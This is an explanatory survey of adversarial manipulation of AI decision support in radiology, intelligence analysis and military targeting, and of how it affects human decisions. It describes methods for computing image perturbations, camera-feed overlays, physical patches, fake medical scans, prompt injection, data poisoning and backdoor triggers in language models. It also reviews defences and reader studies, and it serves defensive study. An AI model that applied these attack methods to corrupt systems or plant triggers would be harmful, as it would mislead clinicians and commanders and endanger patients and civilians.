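# Adversarial manipulation of AI decision support and its effect on human decisions

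## What AI decision support is and where an attacker can interfere

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or summary and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, intelligence services to process more reports than their staff can read, and armed forces to draw up lists of possible targets. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing the system's data, inputs, outputs or explanations to cause a wrong result. It causes harm by influencing the person's decision. If a radiologist or commander rejects a corrupted recommendation, the decision is unaffected, though the episode may change their opinion of the software.

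Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list three things a support system may do: describe (filter and flag information), predict (for example, forecast enemy troop movements) and recommend (propose a course of action or nominate a target). An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. If it misidentifies a target, the mistake can lead straight to an attack, whereas the same mistake by a support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Wolf's definition in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* allows the system to propose a person as a target but leaves the final decision to an operator.

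The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm in use. The US Patriot missile system can work as either, because it has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. Walker and Smeddle, in a UK Government concept note of May 2024, describe a continuum from human-only to machine-only decisions. Decisions can also shift toward the machine-only end without anyone changing the mode. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. A system whose operator approves everything is no better protected against an attacker than an autonomous weapon.

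Radiologists, intelligence analysts and commanders use decision support under quite different conditions. In breast screening, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an image classifier can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, sort the scans by expected likelihood of cancer before anyone reads them, or advise the radiologist during the reading. Only the advising classifier is decision support in the full sense, but sorting can also affect radiologists, who may unconsciously shift their threshold for suspicion when the software gives them a batch of scans likely to show cancer. In any case, the radiologist can examine the scan directly.

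Analysts use this software because they cannot read most of the source material themselves. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), estimates that it would take millions of analysts to get through the available material. A language model can condense it, and the analyst then reads the summary and perhaps a few of the originals. The guide also separates puzzles, which have an answer one can check (where is the enemy going to attack?), from mysteries, which do not (what will a country's foreign policy be in ten years' time?). An analyst working on a mystery may never find out that a summary misled them.

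Targeting tools leave the commander even further from the raw data. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that nominate people whose daily behaviour correlates with that of other suspects. They also describe an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", that reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target is at a particular place. The commander sees a name or a ranking, which an opponent has strong reason to falsify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that AI is particularly vulnerable to failure in such settings, where opponents may tamper with data or exploit weaknesses.

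### The chain from input to decision

The three settings share one structure. An input *x* (a scan, a set of reports, sensor data) goes into the model. The model returns a prediction *ŷ* and often an explanation *e*, such as a highlighted region or a paragraph of reasons. The person reads both, adds what they know from elsewhere, and makes the final decision *d*:

*x* → model → (*ŷ*, *e*) → person → *d*

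Before *x* arrives, developers have trained the model, often on data and with components that other people supplied. After *d*, the person may learn whether the advice was good, and they carry that experience into the next case. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, emphasize that a clinician who consults the same assistant about one patient after another is making a linked sequence of decisions, each influenced by the ones before.

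An attacker can interfere at any of these places.

| Link | What the attacker does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds false or mislabelled examples (data poisoning) | Mislabelled scans teach a classifier to pass over one type of lesion |
| Model and code | Alters the model's parameters or a software library it depends on | A supplier delivers a targeting tool that misreads any vehicle with a certain mark |
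| Reference documents | Plants crafted material where a language model looks things up (also data poisoning) | A forged report enters the analyst's database |
| Input *x* | Adds a perturbation to an image or signal, or hides instructions in a text (prompt injection) | A web page carries a hidden instruction to leave one company out of the summary |
| Prediction *ŷ* | Replaces the result after the model has computed it | An intruder in the hospital network changes "suspicious" to "normal" |
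| Explanation *e* | Supplies convincing reasons for a wrong answer | A targeting tool cites real but irrelevant movements |
| The person's experience | Times the errors so that the person trusts too much or too little | Weeks of accurate advice precede one decisive error |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks on the model and the data that goes into it. For models that classify or predict, it lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training data, the training labels, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query it and read the answers. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform, such as the intruder in the hospital network, to ordinary cybersecurity. The explanation has had less attention. *When AI Persuades*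 (2026) treats it as a target in its own right, arguing that a plausible rationale can keep a user's trust high while the prediction misleads them.

A wrong output looks the same on the screen whether or not an attacker caused it. Language models sometimes invent facts without an adversary's involvement, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude that kind of inaccuracy from their taxonomy for this reason. Ordinary errors occur wherever the model is weak, but an attacker can target the one scan or convoy that matters, wait for a busy night, and try again after a failure. A system's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attack, even when its everyday error rate is low and well documented.

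### What attackers want and what they know

The most familiar aim is to cause a particular wrong decision, such as a radiologist reading a tumour as healthy tissue or a commander mistaking a missile launcher for a lorry. Vassilev and colleagues call it an integrity violation when the model produces the predictions the attacker wants. An attacker with this aim needs the person to keep relying on the system, so the errors have to be few or hard to see.

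An attacker may want people to abandon a useful system, in which case obvious errors help. Fan and colleagues argue that users who have seen a few obvious mistakes hesitate to use the system on later tasks. They treat this as a limit on the attacker, since an attack cannot influence someone who ignores the model. This is true if the attacker wants a particular wrong decision. But if a commander decides better with the tool than without it, an opponent also succeeds by driving the commander away from it. This outcome is easy to miss when attacks are classified by their effect on the model, because the software still runs.

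Delay is a third aim. Vassilev and colleagues use the term availability breakdown for attacks that deny people timely and reliable access to a system, and these include energy-latency attacks, which an attacker can mount merely by sending queries. An attacker can slow the person down as well as the machine. Each doubtful output that an analyst has to check by hand costs time, even when the analyst gets the answer right in the end. (The taxonomy's remaining goal, the theft of private information about the model or its training data, does not itself alter a decision, but stolen details can help with an attack that does.)

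Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A white-box attacker may also know the system's defences and can then design an attack to get past them, called an adaptive attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's interior and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs, as any customer of a commercial product could. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

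Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. Walker and Smeddle point out that adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misclassify them) often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can develop them on their own model and use them against one whose internals they have never seen. Walker and Smeddle also suggest that a military model with private training data and tighter security may be less vulnerable than the models in the research literature. Both points seem fair, and how much secrecy helps will depend on the system.

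Fan and colleagues extend the white-box assumption to the human. Their attacker knows how the person's reliance on the model changes and at what point the person will stop following it. A real attacker would have to estimate this from observation, so results based on this assumption describe a worst case.

### Trust, reliance and the quality of a decision

Trust, as most questionnaires measure it, is a person's belief that the system's advice is good. A radiologist who rates a classifier six out of seven for dependability trusts it. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. An analyst who adopts the model's assessment in 45 cases out of 50 relies on it 90% of the time. Trust and reliance can differ, since the same radiologist may still reread every scan from scratch. Some definitions combine them. Walker and Smeddle, for example, use a definition from the organisational scholars Mayer,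 Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and this overlaps with reliance. The distinction matters for attacks because an attacker benefits only from what people do.

People can over-rely on AI advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a radiologist who would have called a scan normal changes the reading because the software marked a spot. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is the better guide, as when a commander sees a tool misplace one convoy and then ignores the next ten positions it reports correctly. The radiology societies' statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* describes algorithm aversion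 as the opposite of automation bias.

Automation bias can be very large. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not involve an attack, since the researchers simulated the system and its mistakes, and the error rate of 12 in 40 is one reason not to apply the percentages to a clinic. But an attacker could arrange the same sequence of credible advice followed by wrong advice.

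Decision quality is how good the final decision is, measured by its accuracy or by the consequences of errors. A radiologist who misses a cancer and one who recalls a healthy patient have each made one error, but the consequences are very different. Later tests can usually establish what was on the scan, whereas intelligence work often has no such check. Dstl acknowledges that people in the field rarely know what would have happened had they acted differently. This makes it hard to show that an AI system helped, and presumably just as hard to show that a manipulated one did harm.

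### Why the model's error rate is not the decision's error rate

Fan and colleagues call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful". Even if an attack makes a classifier wrong on every scan it targets, the error rate of the human decisions could still be almost anything. It depends on how often people follow wrong advice, how often they reject right advice and how well they would have done unaided.

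A small experiment on brain scans shows that the effect of wrong AI output depends on who reads it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. These were again ordinary errors, not attacks. Inexperienced readers correctly rated the false-alarm cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while the total for very experienced readers stayed at 19. The 11 errors that inexperienced readers made without the AI cannot be attributed to the software. With only nine readers split into three groups, the exact figures are not reliable, but the differences between groups are hard to attribute to the model, which gave all of them the same false findings.

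People can also catch an error without seeing the manipulated input. Fan and colleagues describe a driver who doesn't notice an altered stop sign but feels the car accelerate when it should brake, and takes over. An analysis that leaves out such interventions will overstate the damage. An analysis that counts only the model's errors can also understate the damage, because a person who has lost confidence in a system may reject correct advice in cases the attacker never touched.

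Research on adversarial attacks has nevertheless looked mainly at the model. Fan and colleagues tried to measure this imbalance using a list of papers on adversarial examples that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini maintained, which gave them 9,275 papers for 2021 to 2025. They kept the 5,719 with at least one human-centred keyword, such as "trust", "behavior" or "confidence", in the title or abstract. A program then scored how close each abstract was in meaning to short descriptions of six topics, with a cut-off of 0.4 out of 1, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Nine papers dealt meaningfully with human factors, about one in a thousand of the original 9,275. Four concerned trust in AI systems, three ethical and social implications, and two human perception of the altered inputs. None fell under impact on decision-making or human-in-the-loop analysis.

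The count is probably too low. More than 60% of the papers passed the keyword filter, so nearly all the narrowing came from the similarity cut-off and the manual check. A paper whose abstract mentions a user experiment in only one sentence could easily miss that cut-off. Carlini's list also covers only arXiv preprints, and medical and human-factors research does not always appear on arXiv. Fan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lu, Li and colleagues on attacks meant to reduce people's reliance on AI, and a 2021 reader study of adversarial medical images by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, so the zero for decision-making cannot hold for the literature as a whole. Even if the method missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, though, the share would be about 1%. The figure is also becoming out of date. The list stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*,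 which announce a continuation of it. Fan and colleagues count 646 papers for 2025, against 2,717 for 2024, so their data evidently cover only part of 2025.

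## Altered images and sensor data

A classifier receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An attacker who changes many of these numbers by a tiny amount can reverse the classifier's answer while the scan looks the same to a radiologist. Random changes hardly ever have this effect, so the attacker has to compute the right ones, usually by reversing the training method so that it alters the image to increase the model's error.

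### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The attacker changes the image to increase the loss, without changing the parameters.

To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens pixels with positive entries and darkens those with negative entries. A limit on how much any pixel may change keeps the alteration hard to see.

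The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full limit in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, which usually makes the attack stronger. In notation close to that of Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, one step is:

*x*ₜ = Π[ *x*ₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *y*)) ]

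- *x*ₜ is the altered image after *t* steps, and *x*₀ is the original.
- *J* is the loss, and *y* is the correct label.
- ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry.
- α is the size of one step.
- Π is the projection. If a pixel has moved further than the limit ε from its original value, Π puts it back at the limit.

Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 2. If its gradient entry stays positive, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces *y* with that answer and subtracts each step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that answer.

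Such small changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. To a first approximation, the change in the loss is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. The attacker has matched the sign of each change to the sign of its gradient entry, so all million terms in the sum for a million-pixel scan are positive. With random noise of the same size, about half the terms are negative, so the terms mostly cancel.

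Joel and colleagues applied PGD to three cancer classifiers with ε set to 0.004, which is about one grey level if brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on lung CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. For each classifier, the accuracies before and after the attack add up to close to 100%. The classifiers choose between two answers, so the attack probably reversed nearly all of their answers, including the wrong ones, which became correct. An attacker who knew the true diagnoses could leave the wrong answers alone and bring accuracy close to zero.

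### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the model. An attacker without one has to train a substitute and rely on images that fool the substitute also fooling the target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker lacks this knowledge. The researchers trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly.

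| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points, on a task where random guessing scores 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any substitute model ends up close to the target model. When they blurred the substitute's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. But real sensors differ by much more than a blur, and tests on military footage suggest that this difference protects the defender far better than secrecy did here.

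### An attack inside the camera feed

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a single overlay that can be added to every frame of a video. This avoids computing a new perturbation for each frame, which would be slow. The researchers call the overlay a patch, but it covers the whole picture. The attacker inserts it digitally between the camera and the detector.

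The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used program that draws a box around each object and labels it. Van Lier and colleagues trained it on footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They then ran the repeated gradient step with "no objects" as the target output. They tried limits from 4 to 11 grey levels out of 255 and settled on 8, at which the overlay was hard to see. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector finds and labels objects.

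An overlay computed only from daytime infrared footage at 1,500 metres lowered the average score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by less than 1%, as expected from the argument about cancelling terms. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of the results for the individual distances is 90%. Overlays computed from two of the vehicles also lowered the score for the other seven, from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 in infrared at night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light.

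Those figures are for an overlay matched to the sensor and its detector. The daytime infrared overlay reduced the score by only 39% on night footage and 29% in visible light, and the visible-light overlay reduced the two infrared detectors' scores by only 7% and 2%. An attacker therefore has to know which camera is in use. Van Lier and colleagues add that the effect on newer, more accurate detectors is unknown.

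In the attack van Lier and colleagues describe, the attacker needs a full copy of the model to compute the overlay, but after that needs only access to the camera's output. An insider could get this access, as could someone who tampers with the system during maintenance or a software update. Van Lier and colleagues consider success unlikely against well-protected military systems, though the consequences could be severe.

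The operator might also notice the attack. Van Lier and colleagues think a trained eye could pick up the overlay's fine texture. Someone watching the same video would also be suspicious if a detector that normally marks people and cars suddenly marked nothing. As a future step, the researchers suggest an overlay that hides only one type of vehicle, which would remove this second clue.

### Patches and false signals in the field

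An attacker who cannot reach the camera feed has to change the scene. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed from the gradient like any other perturbation. The patch covers a small area but can change that area by any amount. A person can see it but may take it for decoration or camouflage. The pattern has to work across a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions because the attacker doesn't control them.

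Zhang and colleagues tested how well this holds up outdoors. In their scenario, one side hides a valuable vehicle from the other side's cameras, radar and radio interception. The other side uses software to search the recordings because people can look at only a small part of them. Human reviewers check only what the software detects, so they cannot correct it when it misses a vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without adversarial patches on the vehicle and along its route. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three detectors they tested. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches also disrupted the detectors at low altitude, where one Jeep could be detected as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera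 could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at military surveillance distances.

They also argue that video favours the defender. If a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second would still reveal the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. As they acknowledge in a note, this assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which is why van Lier and colleagues used only every fifteenth frame to train their detector. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps could be much longer than 3.3 seconds. Their argument about the limit on distance is stronger.

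Other trials of physical changes have been even smaller. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note for the US Army's engineering research centre, Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph 1:35 plastic models of two armoured vehicles. They found that changing the models' appearance made a classifier perform worse.

Attacking radar requires different methods because paint does not alter a radar image. The attacker has to send extra energy back to the receiver. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, does this cheaply and shows up as a bright spot. When Zhang and colleagues simulated one-foot reflectors on military vehicles, the detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. Retraining on images with reflectors was an easy defence and raised the score to 56. Bright spots also draw attention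 to the place the attacker wants to hide, and may lead the defender to inspect it with a camera.

Unlike a reflector, a transmitter can insert noise or false objects anywhere in the radar image. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that such signals could fool a human analyst as well as the software. An attacker who can do this has little reason to use perturbations that fool only the AI.

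Sound gave a similar result. A model identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin voice clips. An attack computed from a model's gradients, with changes too faint to hear, reduced this to 70%. Added static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener wouldn't notice, seriously reduced accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the gradient attack's inventors designed it to corrupt transcripts. The attack can make transcription software write "continue forward" when the speaker says "we plan on retreating". But it failed when Zhang and colleagues played the altered audio into a microphone and sent it by radio.

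Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This seems right for physical attacks, particularly if the defender has more than one kind of sensor, since a printed pattern does not affect radar. However, they left out attacks delivered inside the network because, they argue, an intruder with such access could do worse things. That is true, but an overlay that removes tanks from the image gives the operator no sign that anything is wrong, unlike a dead camera. Van Lier and colleagues studied this kind of attack from inside the network. Zhang and colleagues also left out decoys, which flood human reviewers with false detections.

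### Altered scans and the radiologists who read them

A projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbation leaves the tumour visible on the scan, so a radiologist who examines the image can still see it and overrule the software. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) instead tested alterations that changed what the scan showed, which could mislead both the radiologist and the model.

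Zhou and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to alter mammograms from a set of 4,346 taken from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer. In a GAN, one network, the generator, is trained to produce images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. One generator inserted cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms, and another removed it from mammograms that showed cancer.

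The researchers had also trained a diagnosis model, which correctly classified 363 of the unaltered test images. Altered versions of these images reversed the model's diagnosis in 251 cases (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer reversed the diagnosis more often (42 of 44 cases) than inserting them (209 of 319).

This result needs qualifying because the model was weak before any attack, catching only 44 of the 74 cancers. The model also counted as "fooled" when it correctly read a false image, for example by reporting no cancer after a generator had erased the tumour. Judged by what the altered images appeared to show, the model was more accurate on them than on the originals, with a 94% chance of ranking a cancer image above a healthy one, compared with 82%.

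Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to spot the altered images. They first looked at 100 mammograms they knew were real, then at 100 more without being told that these were real too. Next, they judged 436 images, about half of them altered. They then studied 100 pairs of original and altered images, with the difference between the two also shown, and finally judged 440 new images, again half altered. For each image they could answer real, not real or unsure.

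| Experience | Altered images spotted, before → after the lesson | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Experience didn't predict success. The best reader had seven years of experience, and the reader with fourteen caught the fewest altered images in the first test. The lesson clearly helped one radiologist, who had twelve years of experience. The reader with thirteen years caught more altered images afterwards but also rejected more real ones, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. Four of the five found removed cancers harder to spot than inserted ones, though there were only 38 such images in the first mixed test. Removing a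 cancer is also more dangerous than inserting one, because the patient goes untreated.

The radiologists never made a diagnosis or saw the model's output, so the experiment does not measure how many clinical decisions the alterations would have changed. They also viewed the images at reduced resolution and without information a clinic would provide, such as earlier scans and the patient's history, so detection could be easier in practice. However, they knew their task was to look for fakes, which is not a radiologist's task in a clinic.

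### Newer studies of fake scans

In 2021 this attack required a large collection of mammograms and the skill to train a GAN, but now a written request to a commercial image generator is enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two such generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to make 1,280 chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions. The generators made half of these from a text description alone and the other half by adding the disease described to a healthy person's X-ray, much as Zhou's generators inserted tumours.

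Four radiologists judged these synthetic X-rays mixed with 320 real ones. They identified 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text but only 34.0% of the edited ones, and wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. When Wang and colleagues showed the radiologists an edited X-ray they had missed next to a real one with the same condition, the radiologists picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the generator. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Clinics seldom have a matching real image for comparison.

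Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, and Wang and colleagues warn that a judgment of "synthetic" would be less reliable where fakes are rare. If one X-ray in a thousand were an edited fake and the radiologists performed as they did in this study, they would raise about 220 false alarms for every fake they caught. No hospital could work with that many false alarms, so inspection by eye is a poor safeguard even when experts do it.

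Tordjman and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice fake X-rays without being warned about them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) announced the study in the release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). According to Healthcare in Europe, the radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of which came from ChatGPT, and were only then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that 7 of the 17 had recognised that some images were synthetic. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. RSNA adds that years of experience again made no difference.

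This study comes closer to measuring decisions because it scored radiologists' diagnoses. The diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. A diagnosis of a fake counted as accurate if it matched the condition depicted, so radiologists would usually diagnose a fracture from a convincing fake of one. Models that might serve as a second check varied in how well they told GPT-4o's images from real ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached 85% and 83% accuracy, ReachMD reports, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59% and 56%. These scores don't measure how easily a perturbation changes the models' diagnoses.

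The difficulty extends beyond X-rays to brain scans. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated how realistic scans looked, and the real scans scored only marginally higher than the AI-generated ones.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-known defence against computed perturbations is adversarial training. During training, developers run an attack such as PGD on the model and add the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels. They repeat this as the model changes, so that it keeps learning from attacks that work on its current version. The repeated attacks require a lot of computation.

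Joel and colleagues used adversarial training, with batches of half normal and half attacked images. On a test set with the same mix, the original models scored about 50%, and adversarial training raised this to 75.8% for CT, 66.6% for mammograms and 87.9% for MRI. As an alternative, the team trained a separate detector to reject attacked images before classification, which gave 75.6%, 76.4% and 74.1%, in the same order.

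A hardened classifier still gives a diagnosis for an attacked scan, while a detector withholds the diagnosis, so the radiologist has to work without one. Joel and colleagues computed their attacks against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker would also design the perturbation to evade the detector, so the detector's scores are probably too high.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Joel and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but readers cannot tell from their mixed test set how large the loss is. Other defences can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image before classifying it, attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy dropped by 20%.

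Suppose hardening a model lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points on clean scans and raises it by 50 on attacked ones. If all errors count equally, hardening improves overall accuracy only when more than about 9% of scans are under attack (5 ÷ 55). Few hospitals are likely to face a rate close to that. The case for hardening therefore depends on errors on attacked cases doing much more harm than other errors, which is plausible when an attacker can choose the most important target, such as a particular convoy.

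Hardened models also remain vulnerable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four strong hardened models for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The models' accuracy is between 71.0% and 79.7% on clean images. It falls to between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when each pixel can change by at most half as much as van Lier and colleagues allowed.

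### Whether hardened models categorise as people do

If a hardened model separated categories roughly where people do, it would mostly make mistakes on images that people also find doubtful, and a user would know when to be careful. Earlier research gave some reason to hope for this, because images designed to influence hardened models also tend to influence human judgments.

Reznik and colleagues tested it with images on which two hardened models disagreed. They assigned each model a different category, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other, and searched the possible outputs of an image generator for a picture that made both models confident in their own category. The search minimised

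*L* = −log *f*(*A*|*x*) − log *g*(*B*|*x*),

where *f*(*A*|*x*) is the probability the first model gives to category *A* for image *x*, and *g*(*B*|*x*) is the second model's probability for category *B*. *L* is close to zero only if both probabilities are close to one. They made 1,008 such images from the six possible pairings of the four models. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories.

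Each model agreed with the participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to target it. The majority vote of the other participants matched the same choices at least 85% of the time. The models did no better on images that all ten viewers had classified the same way.

The average of 50% over the four models follows from the experiment's design, because the two targeted models always disagree and every human answer therefore matches exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown one model matching human answers much more often than the others, but none did.

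Seventeen other hardened models that played no part in making the images give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models that resisted attacks better were not measurably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains the model's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and gives no direct guidance about where the boundary should run beyond that distance. An inserted tumour or a large patch can lie well outside it.

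A model certified as resistant to attack can still be confidently wrong about an image that looks perfectly clear to a person. Someone who examines the image can catch this kind of error, often more easily than a subtle one, but a commander who receives only the label "lorry" can't catch it and can't tell from the certification that the label is wrong. The participants were members of the public who sorted images of frogs, lions and lorries without AI advice, so the size of the gap may be different for radiologists reading scans.

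## Poisoned documents and training data in language-model systems

An attacker can often corrupt a language model's advice by planting text where the model will read it, without computing any gradients. The people who rely on the advice may have nothing to check it against, since analysts ask for summaries of material they have no time to read.

### How a language-model adviser produces an answer

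Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example questions and answers so that it behaves like an assistant. After that, its parameters stay fixed until they train it again.

Many advisory systems add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents and picks the few passages closest in meaning to the question. It combines these passages with the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the question to form the prompt, from which the model writes its answer. The analyst sees the answer, perhaps with links to some of the sources.

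The model receives the prompt as one continuous sequence of tokens. Markers can show where a document starts and ends, but the model has only learned from examples to treat documents as material to work with and the developer's text as instructions, and its architecture does not guarantee that it will do so.

| Stage | What an attacker can plant | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | False statements, or a hidden trigger | Until developers retrain or replace the model, though further training on clean text can weaken a trigger |
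| Searched collection | A document with a false claim | Until someone removes it |
| Prompt | An instruction hidden in a document, an image or the user's own message | Usually one conversation, but it returns whenever the system retrieves the same document |
| Summary | Nothing directly, but the user may copy a false sentence into a new report | As long as other people draw on that report |

### False statements and triggers in the training data

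The simplest way to poison a model is to put false statements in the text it learns from. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by adding medical misinformation to a popular training dataset, where it made up 0.001% of the data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The increase is modest, but a hospital that chose between models by these test scores would have no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

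A trigger is harder to find because it affects the model only when a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt, so developers who test the model without that phrase see normal behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents an attacker needs to plant a trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

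The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text when the trigger was absent. The researchers trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all.

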